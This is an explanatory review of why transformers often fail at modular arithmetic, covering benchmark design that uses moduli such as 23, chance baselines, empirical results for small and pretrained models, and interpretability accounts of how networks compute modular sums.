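# Why transformers fine-tuned on symbolic reasoning tasks often fail at modular arithmetic

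## What is modular addition, and why is it put into reasoning tests?

Modular addition is addition on a circle of numbers. A clock works this way: eight hours after nine o'clock comes five o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. The number at which counting starts again is the modulus (the usual letters are p and q). The numbers on the circle, from 0 to p − 1, are the residues, the remainders that division by p can leave. A sum that passes the modulus wraps around. In ordinary arithmetic 9 + 8 makes 17; modulo 12 the sum wraps once, which takes away 12 and leaves 5. For two residues a and b the whole rule is:

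(a + b) mod p = a + b if a + b is less than p, and a + b − p otherwise.

The rule for modular addition fits on one line, but transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, often fail at it after training on reasoning problems that include it as a step. An error in one residue carries into every later value that depends on it. This makes a low score on the final answers hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the right steps or may have found them all and made mistakes in the addition.

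Longer sums wrap around the modulus more often. A sum of sixteen residues modulo 257 can wrap up to fifteen times, and wraps seven or eight times on average. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) treat this count as a measure of difficulty.

### The models and the ways of testing them

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols from a fixed list. A small number is usually one token, while a long one is split into several. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every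 token on its list. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside these layers, to make the right next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. It can change all the weights, or it can freeze them and train small added matrices. The best-known method that freezes them is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an update of rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2% as many.

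Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems that the experimenters kept out of training. Modular addition needs this check badly. There are only 529 pairs of residues modulo 23, and a network that has stored 400 of them scores 100% on those 400 without knowing anything about the other 129. (Sometimes held-out accuracy climbs only long after the training examples are fitted, a delay called grokking.)

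A model can answer directly, without writing intermediate steps, or it can write out a chain of thought first. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matters so much. The model has to compute a direct answer in a fixed number of layers. When it writes out steps, they go back into the model as input, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the solution.

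### What designers gain from a modulus

An early example is *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018), which tests whether networks can work out the structure of nested lists such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], whose value is 9. Nangia and Bowman chose easy operations because they were testing parsing. One of the four operations is a sum modulo 10, which turns the list 8, 12, 6, 3 into 9 instead of 29 and keeps every answer to a single digit.

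The most common reason for using a modulus is to keep numbers small. Feng and colleagues point out that only p numbers exist modulo p, so each can have its own token, like a plus sign or a bracket. They take p to be prime, which makes division work too. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, chose a modulus of 23 to keep numbers from splitting into several tokens and to avoid errors in large calculations. Intermediate results can also grow large in nested formulas. *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models* (2024) reduces them modulo 100 because it tests whether models can carry out a sequence of operations, not whether they can handle many digits. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025) does the same so that test problems never contain longer numbers than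 the training data.

Using a modulus also spreads the answers evenly. If b is equally likely to be any residue, whatever a is, then so is a + b, because adding a only rotates the circle. Ordinary sums, however, cluster in the middle. Of the 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22, there are 23 that add up to 22, but only one that adds up to 0 and one that adds up to 44. A model can exploit this by guessing middle totals without adding anything.

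For the same reason, the size of the operands, the numbers being added, doesn't indicate the size of the answer. Modulo 23, 11 + 11 is 22, 11 + 12 is 0, and 22 + 22 is 21. Whether the operands are odd or even doesn't help either, because each wrap subtracts 23, which switches the sum between odd and even. Under an even modulus such as 10 or 100, this clue remains, since two even numbers always have an even sum.

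Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, uses modular arithmetic in the Mano task, which tests whether a model can combine stored facts without writing out steps. Modular arithmetic suits this test because it provides a manageable number of facts, in three 23 by 23 tables for addition, subtraction and multiplication. A problem such as "+ * a b − c d" means (a × b) + (c − d) modulo 23. Each operator comes before its operands, so the problem needs no brackets. The generator draws the operands uniformly from 0 to 22, and the hardest version chains sixteen operations. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the task with the same modulus.

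### iGSM, a reasoning test modulo 23

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, the test that did most to spread the modulus 23. iGSM imitates GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, but a program generates its problems, so the supply is endless and a checker can verify every step of a solution. Each problem describes things arranged in layers, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks. Each stated quantity has one sentence, which gives it either as a number from 0 to 22 or in terms of other quantities, and the generator shuffles these sentences. Some quantities, such as the total number of backpacks in a school, are not stated, and the model has to infer from the layers how to compute them.

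Ye and colleagues wanted to study only this tracing of dependencies. They used arithmetic modulo 23 to avoid "errors from computation involving large numbers", and noted that even GPT-4, then a leading model, could get 3 × (4 + 10) + 12 × (5 + 6) wrong. The modulus may not keep calculation out of the result, since the network still has to learn the arithmetic tables for 23.

One of their easier problems asks how many backpacks Central High has. Two of its six sentences concern another school and are irrelevant. The rest lead to the answer like this:

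| Quantity | Ordinary arithmetic | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio (given) | 17 | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio (given) | 13 | 13 |
| Film studios in Central High: the sum of the two above | 17 + 13 = 30 | 30 − 23 = 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio: 12 more than messenger backpacks plus film studios | 12 + 13 + 30 = 55 | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, so 9 |
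| All backpacks in each film studio | 55 + 13 = 68 | 9 + 13 = 22 |
| All backpacks in Central High: studios times backpacks per studio | 30 × 68 = 2,040 | 7 × 22 = 154, so 16 |

The two columns agree because 2,040 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. Reducing at every step gives the same residue as reducing once at the end, and the model doesn't have to handle the four-digit number. With this method, a model that skips one reduction and writes 30 instead of 7 is outside the range of permitted answers, even though its ordinary arithmetic is correct.

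iGSM counts this as seven operations: one for each of the two given values, two for the daypacks in each film studio, and one for each remaining line. In the medium version, models train on problems of up to fifteen operations and face up to 23 in the tests; in the hard version the limits are 21 and 32. Training and test problems never share a solution template, the skeleton that remains after removing the numbers and names. The hard version has at least 90 trillion templates at 21 operations, far too many for a small model to store.

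Ye and colleagues trained their models from scratch because nobody can say which school problems a pretrained model has already seen. They used fine-tuning only to inspect the finished models, freezing the original weights and training a rank-8 update on the input layer and a simple classifier on top. Much of the evidence on modular arithmetic also comes from small models trained from scratch, so applying it to a fine-tuned commercial model requires some care.

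### How a model that has learned nothing scores

When all p residues are equally likely, blind guessing is right once in p tries. Chance accuracy is therefore 1/p, or 4.3% modulo 23.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the correct residue and ln is the natural logarithm. A model with no information does best by giving each of the p residues a probability of 1/p, so its loss on every answer is −ln(1/p), or ln p. Favouring some residues would raise its average loss, because the logarithm falls faster below 1/p than it rises above it.

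| Modulus | Chance accuracy | Chance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 23 | 4.3% | 3.14 |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.08 |
| 257 | 0.4% | 5.55 |

For addition modulo 23, a loss curve that stays flat at 3.14 thus indicates that the model has learned only which tokens count as answers. A loss of 2.4 would be equivalent to narrowing the choice to about eleven residues. Held-out loss can also rise well above ln p while accuracy stays at chance, which suggests that the model has memorised its training sums and assigns high probability to wrong answers on the others.

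These figures apply only to the answer token. Allen-Zhu computes the training loss over the whole text of each problem, including the operands. Random operands are unpredictable, so even a perfect model has an average loss of at least ln 23 on each one, and the total loss never comes near zero.

Multiplication also makes answers less evenly spread. A product is zero whenever either factor is zero, which happens for 45 of the 529 pairs modulo 23, or 8.5%, and in a long problem those zeros can carry through later multiplications. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that always answering 0 scores about 15% on iGSM. On a modulo 5 version that Ye and colleagues gave to GPT-4, the same strategy scored about 32%, compared with the 20% expected if answers were evenly spread.

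This difference affects how to interpret results. Puduppully and colleagues trained one iGSM model to answer directly and another to write out its steps. On problems with twenty operations, the direct model scored 18.0% and the other scored 83.3%. The direct model seems to have learned a fair amount if the floor is 4.3%, but it has learned next to nothing about problems of that length if the floor is 15%.

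### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "modular addition" for at least three different tasks, and results on one do not automatically carry over to another.

In the simplest version, the model adds two operands under a fixed modulus p. The problem is then a table with p² entries, and each sum wraps around at most once. Small networks can learn it completely. Saxena and colleagues list earlier work in which transformers reached 100% accuracy with moduli as high as 401.

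For a fixed modulus, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of operands. Sixteen operands modulo 257 allow about 3.6 × 10³⁸ different inputs, of which Saxena and colleagues could show their models only ten million. Their baseline was a transformer with an ordinary loss and uniformly drawn operands, and only 1.3% of its answers had an error of at most 0.5% of the modulus. That margin covers the correct residue and one neighbour on each side, or three residues out of 257, so guessing would score 1.2%. The baseline therefore did about as well as guessing, on a task that differs from the solved one only in the number of operands.

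Reasoning tests seldom give the operands directly. The model has to read them out of a text or derive them from earlier results. Lin and colleagues use chains such as a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5, where c depends on the two earlier results, and iGSM puts the same structure into English sentences. The smallest case is in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), where the model is given b = 17 and has to find b + 19 modulo 59. It must look up b, a step called variable binding, and then add. Exoo and colleagues held out about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so a model that was not trained on 1 + 3 was not trained on c + 3 with c = 1 either. Their small transformer ended above 98% on both plain and variable sums, but for part of its training it added numbers almost perfectly while still failing to add the values of variables. Anyone who tested it only on variable sums during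 that period would have wrongly concluded that it could not add modulo 59.

The text of a problem can also specify the modulus. For example, 45 + 80 is 28 modulo 97, 24 modulo 101 and 12 modulo 113, so a model that sees a new modulus in each problem cannot rely on a single table of sums.

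## Where do language models fail at it, and where do they succeed?

Leading language models can do advanced number theory when they can write out their steps or run code. Failures at modular addition occur in small models, after short fine-tuning runs, and when models must answer directly. A small transformer can learn to add two residues under a fixed modulus almost perfectly, but it often fails when the sum has many operands or is longer than the sums in its training data. General-purpose models do badly when the modulus changes from question to question and they must answer directly.

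### Small transformers trained from scratch

Most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than any commercial language model. The transformer in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a typical example, has one layer and fewer than a million weights, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has eight billion. Its task is to add two residues modulo 113. There are only 6,328 such problems if 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 count as one and doubles such as 4 + 4 are left out.

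*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses the modulus 97 and trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs. The share is deliberately low because the study is about grokking, or delayed generalization, and networks trained on more of the pairs learn to add without the delay.

Small networks can also handle operands they have to look up, as in *Assign and Add*, but the baseline that Saxena and colleagues trained on sixteen operands did little better than guessing.

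Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) reported an early negative result on long calculations in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained several types of network on fifteen tasks, ranked by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Four of the tasks amount to arithmetic modulo 5. The networks trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and were tested on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols, without writing any steps. The transformers had five layers, and each of their scores is the best of 150 training runs, which differed in random starting weights, learning rate and method of marking positions.

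| Task, modulo 5 | Transformer | LSTM | Best network with added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations without brackets, such as 1 + 2 − 4 | 24.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Calculations with brackets | 32.5% | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| Finding the unknown in an equation | 25.7% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| Position after a series of single steps around a circle | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

An LSTM, an older type of network, reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state. For a calculation without brackets, it only has to store the result so far, which is one of five residues, and it got every long one right. On the same problems, the transformer stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing.

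The transformer's 32.5% on calculations with brackets may be no better than always answering 0. As in iGSM, multiplication makes zero the most common answer. If sums, differences and products are equally common at every level of the brackets, zero is the answer to about a third of long expressions. But the transformer clearly did learn something that carried over to longer inputs in the walk around the circle, which involves only addition and subtraction.

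Delétang and colleagues report that all the networks performed almost as well as possible in training, so the low scores come from the change in length. They suspect the cause is the positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each symbol is. Beyond 40 symbols, this signal takes values that did not occur in training. On another of the fifteen tasks, string reversal, activity in the first layer was similar for 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for 150.

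### Pretrained models that wrote out their steps in 2024

Two years later, Dave, Kifer and colleagues gave a similar task to eight pretrained models in *Investigating Symbolic Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024). They used the modulus 10, kept the brackets and told the models to think step by step. The expressions ranged in length from 5 to 2,000, with 100 problems for each length. All eight lost accuracy as the expressions grew. GPT-4 did best. The four open models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, did far worse than the four commercial ones even on short expressions. In one example, Llama 2 13B turned −180 + 72 into 152 and then gave 152 as its result modulo 10, although a result modulo 10 must be between 0 and 9.

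In the same study, Dave and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on symbolic tasks has little effect, but they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and only on adding lists of two-digit numbers (1,500 training examples) and counting a given letter in a string (1,200). They did not fine-tune any model on modular arithmetic. Accuracy rose on short inputs and fell slightly on long ones. Because the training sets were so small, the results are better evidence about short fine-tuning runs than about what fine-tuning can achieve.

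Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti examined single operations more closely in *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models*. They compared Llama 2 Chat with MAmmoTH and MetaMath, two versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematical problems. Each model had versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and all of them wrote out steps. The test formulas had one to four levels of nesting. Some were ListOps formulas built from minimum, maximum and sum modulo 10, with two to four operands per operation. Others were sums, differences and products of numbers from −99 to 99, for which the models had to reduce every intermediate result modulo 100.

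Larger models and fine-tuned models generally did better. On ListOps, the largest MetaMath model gained 17% over the chat model of the same size, and the largest MAmmoTH model gained 9%. Most of the improvement came on formulas with one or two levels. On formulas with four levels, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the chat models.

On the simplest formulas, the largest chat model almost never missed a minimum or a maximum, but it did worse than its smaller versions on the sum modulo 10, which became its hardest operation. The largest fine-tuned models were almost perfect on the same sums. Petruzzellis and colleagues presume that the fine-tuned models had seen sums modulo 10 more often in training.

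Every model, including the largest fine-tuned ones, had trouble with reduction modulo 100. Size and fine-tuning helped mainly on formulas with a positive result. In the models' written steps, the vast majority of the remaining errors came from the modulo operation, which was harder with negative numbers.

Some of these errors may come from a difference in convention. The prompt told the models to "keep the last two digits of the number with the sign", so −109 becomes −9. Under the usual mathematical definition of modulo 100, −109 becomes 91, which is also what Python returns. A model that answered 91 would therefore have scored zero for that problem.

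### Direct answers, before and after fine-tuning

Pretrained models are good at short, ordinary sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where "modular" means digit by digit and doesn't refer to a modulus, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 got every simple addition right, while OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored 99.0% and 98.5%. None of the four was fine-tuned specifically for arithmetic.

The results are much worse when the question includes a modulus. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with operands from 1 to 200 and moduli from 2 to 100. The model did badly on most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24, although it did better on questions about weekdays, months and hours that require the same sums. Large operands explain only part of the gap, because the model still did worse on 7, 12 and 24 than on the calendar and clock questions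 when the sums were no larger than three times the modulus.

The most direct test is to fine-tune a pretrained model on remainders, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did in *Number Cookbook*. They built a benchmark of 41 number tasks, one of which is finding the remainder when one whole number is divided by another. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all 41 tasks together, using rank-128 LoRA and 100,000 examples for each task and number length. The run lasted 800 steps, less than one pass through the data.

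They then fine-tuned a second copy to follow written rules on some of the tasks. This copy receives a short program for the calculation and writes the result of each line before it answers. The table gives the share of correct remainders by the length of the longer number.

| Model | Way of answering | 6 digits | 7 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Direct | 1% | 0% | 0% |
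| Qwen2-72B, not fine-tuned | Direct | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Direct | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Written steps | 67% | 43% | Too long to test |

Fine-tuning worked on other tasks. The same model, answering directly, added seven-digit decimal numbers correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy on remainders rose only from almost nothing to 5 or 8%. Writing out steps raised accuracy much further, but the copy that wrote steps and the copy that answered directly were trained on different mixtures of tasks, so the steps may not account for the whole gap. Answers with steps also took about 17 times as long as direct ones, and at eight digits the steps exceeded the 2,000-token limit.

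These remainders are harder to compute than the sums in most reasoning tests. The shorter number has at least half as many digits as the longer one, so the modulus is usually in the hundreds or thousands, and the model has to carry out a long division. The modulus also changes with every question, whereas iGSM always uses the same one.

The benchmark also includes modular addition under the name "digit add". In this task, the model adds two numbers column by column and ignores the carries, so each column is a sum modulo 10. For example, 12345 and 34567 give 46802. GPT-4o got no more than half of the digits right even on the shortest numbers. The fine-tuned Llama stayed above half for numbers of up to 20 digits but never reached 90%. Half is a weak result, because ordinary addition with carries already gives the right digit in roughly half of the columns.

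*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) studied a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, after fine-tuning on ordinary arithmetic. It trained simple classifiers to read numbers from the model's internal vectors just before the answer. The classifiers could recover the last digit of each operand, but hardly ever the last digit of the sum, which is the sum modulo 10. Extra training on number tasks made that digit easy to recover too. The model still broke down when adding numbers with more digits, so encoding the right residue was not enough to give it a general method of addition.

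Few studies have directly tested large pretrained models fine-tuned on a modular step. These two leave out the case closest to the reasoning tests, in which such a model trains on problems with one small modulus, such as 23. The small networks in the previous experiments did train on a single modulus. Llama's poor results with changing moduli therefore do not show that it would fail at the simpler single-modulus task after enough training.

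### Stronger models in 2026

The commercial models in those tests date from 2024. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They point out that AI systems win medals at international mathematics competitions and help prove new results, but make mistakes adding two numbers. Their test used ordinary addition, without a modulus. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave every model 100 sums and asked it to write only the answer.

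For every model that could not run code, accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy fell unevenly, however. GPT-5 did better when the digit count was a multiple of three, probably because it splits numbers into three-digit tokens and such numbers leave no shorter token at the end.

Most of the errors fell into two groups. In some, the model shifted one number by a few places, as if it had misaligned the columns in a long addition. In others, it carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

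The mistakes with carries are relevant to modular addition, even though the test had no modulus. Each column of an ordinary sum is added modulo 10, and a carry means that the column has wrapped around. The models made the most mistakes where a difference of one in the column total determined whether the column wrapped around.

Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits these mistakes. If a model gets each difficult carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n such carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per carry, the model has a 90% chance of getting a sum with ten difficult carries right, and a 37% chance with a hundred. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply with length even if the model performs each step well. This weakens the argument of Dave and colleagues, who took the decline on longer problems as a sign that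 language models store pairs of questions and answers instead of learning rules.

Models still make more errors on longer calculations, even when the steps are written out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps to carry out in order. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The models often answered too early, gave no answer or skipped steps. The procedures used ordinary arithmetic, but a long chain of modular sums also requires carrying out many steps in order.

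Running code avoids most of these errors. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute programs did not show the drop in accuracy on long sums, because it usually wrote a short Python script. It still made occasional mistakes when it did not use the script or miscopied the result. Adding a modulus barely lengthens such a script, since the sum of a and b modulo 23 is written (a + b) % 23 in Python.

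## What does a network that has learned modular addition compute?

The best-understood networks for modular addition turn each residue into an angle and add the angles. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to wrap the sum around.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does modular addition by examining its internals. The network was a one-layer transformer that added two residues modulo 113 after training on 30% of the pairs. Its vectors had 128 numbers, and its feed-forward network had 512 ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

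### Adding angles

The algorithm has three steps. Below, w stands for 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The embedding, the table that gives each token its vector, places residue a on a circle at the angle wa. The vector contains the point's two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the coordinates of a and b into those of the summed angle:
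   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). It does this for a few frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score wins.

If p is prime, the cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right residue.

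Step 2 requires multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the vectors from earlier positions by weights that depend on the input. In the network trained on addition modulo 113, two of the four attention heads computed such products, and the other two mainly strengthened the signals from the embedding.

### A worked example modulo 7

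For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each residue is one seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, past the one before, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle of 2.

The network works only with the angles' coordinates, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The formulas in step 2 combine these into (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2.

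At frequency 2, consecutive residues are two sevenths of a turn apart, and the same steps apply. The table shows the scores for all seven answers.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
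| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores highest at either frequency, but only by 0.38. The closest wrong answers are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Because these differ between frequencies, adding the scores lowers all four and increases the lead to 1.60. Adding frequency 3, the only other distinct frequency modulo 7, would give the right answer 3 points and every wrong answer −0.5.

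With a larger modulus, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the next best. Modulo 113, the right answer's score is only 0.0015 higher. The network could widen this gap by scaling up all its scores, but that requires larger weights, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training.

Nanda and colleagues show how the five frequencies in their network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) compensate for each other. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

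### How well the algorithm fits the network

A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all input pairs and possible answers. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in which the feed-forward layer represented those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among the 113 possible answers.

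Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, still presents the trigonometric algorithm as the one such networks learn.

### The pizza variant

Not every network adds the angles this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. They call angle addition the "clock" and the second method the "pizza".

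A pizza network also places the residues on circles, but then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that this step only adds the two embeddings, while a clock network has to multiply them.

The midpoint's direction from the centre of the circle gives the answer. Modulo 7, 5 and 4 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 4.5 steps round the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1 step. These directions are 3.5 steps apart, which is half a turn. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. The region around each line consists of two opposite wedges.

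To treat both ends of a line alike, the network needs absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The midpoint lies at half the summed angle, so the network also has to double it. It can do so approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for answer c is then about

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the method's weakness because it depends on how far apart the operands are. If they lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer. This cuts the right answer's lead for 6 + 3 from 0.38 to 0.08. But at frequency 2, 6 and 3 are close together, and using both frequencies raises the lead to 0.76.

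Zhong and colleagues tested this on a transformer whose attention they fixed at a constant value so that attention could not help with multiplication. They reduced the embedding to one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, failing completely at certain distances between the operands, and 91.4% right with three. A standard transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the operands.

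As attention moved in small steps from constant to normal, the networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching later. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

These results do not cover every network that can add. By a strict test, only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

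### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one method. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

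This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus has no such factors, so the groups can't be exact. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks instead use approximate groups of residues that lie close together on one of the circles.

In the table for 5 + 4, the answers with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3, which are neighbours on the circle. At frequency 2, the residues lie on the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the answers with positive scores are 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 has a positive score at both frequencies.

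Each new frequency rules out more answers, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove this for frequencies chosen at random. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. A modulus ten times as large needs six frequencies for the same average lead per frequency.

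The account was tested on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, using many moduli and training settings. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted. Replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves did not lower accuracy. For addition modulo 66, where exact groups exist, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

The account covers both the clock and the pizza partly because it leaves out how a network combines the two operands, which is where the two methods differ. It is therefore compatible with the findings of Zhong and colleagues and doesn't replace them. The account is also incomplete, since McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding use every available frequency instead of a few.

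### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

Reasoning tests such as iGSM and Mano also require multiplying residues. Earlier studies found no simple pattern of frequencies in networks trained on multiplication, which suggested that these networks use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found that the pattern appears once the residues are reordered.

Under a prime modulus, the powers of a suitable number include every nonzero residue. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a residue is the exponent that produces it, so the logarithm of 4 is 4 and the logarithm of 5 is 5. Multiplying residues corresponds to adding their logarithms, here modulo 6. For 5 × 4, the logarithms add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 20 is also 6 modulo 7.

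Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, on multiplication modulo 113. When the residues were analyzed in their usual order, the embedding used all frequencies about equally, and none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency. When they were reordered by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out in the embedding, and 496 neurons each responded mainly to a single frequency. The network had apparently learned to multiply by adding discrete logarithms on circles.

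The same pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113. For 113, it appeared in about 80% of training runs. Nguyen did not remove the frequencies to see whether the network would fail, so the evidence is weaker than for addition. The training problems also left out zero, which has no logarithm, so a model for iGSM or Mano would have to handle zero separately.

### How wide a network needs to be for many operands

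The trigonometric formulas become much longer with more operands. The cosine of a sum of two angles expands into two products. For three angles there are four products, and for sixteen angles there are 32,768, each with sixteen factors. A network with one hidden layer that follows this formula has to produce all of them at once.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, studied such networks in theory. Their neurons raise the total input to the power of n, the number of operands. They prove that 2²ⁿ⁻² × (p − 1) neurons are enough for the solution with the widest possible margin between right and wrong answers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, derive a smaller number for an exact solution, (n + 1) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (p − 1)/2 for an odd modulus. They also prove that exponential growth is in general unavoidable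 for this kind of network. Modulo 257, the two formulas give:

| Operands | Li and colleagues, widest margin | Marchetti and colleagues, exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 768 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 5,120 |
| 8 | 4.2 million | 147,456 |
| 16 | 275 billion | 71 million |

A network with more layers can avoid the problem by adding the operands in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, which takes four rounds for sixteen operands. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can keep a running sum. In both cases, the width needed for each addition stays the same however many operands there are. Marchetti and colleagues prove that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

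*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons in a single hidden layer are enough to add any number of operands modulo p. The network first adds the residues into an ordinary total t, then takes the sine of 2πt/p, which has the same value for totals that differ by a multiple of p. The paper also shows that the width of a ReLU network must grow at least in proportion to the number of operands once there are many more operands than residues.

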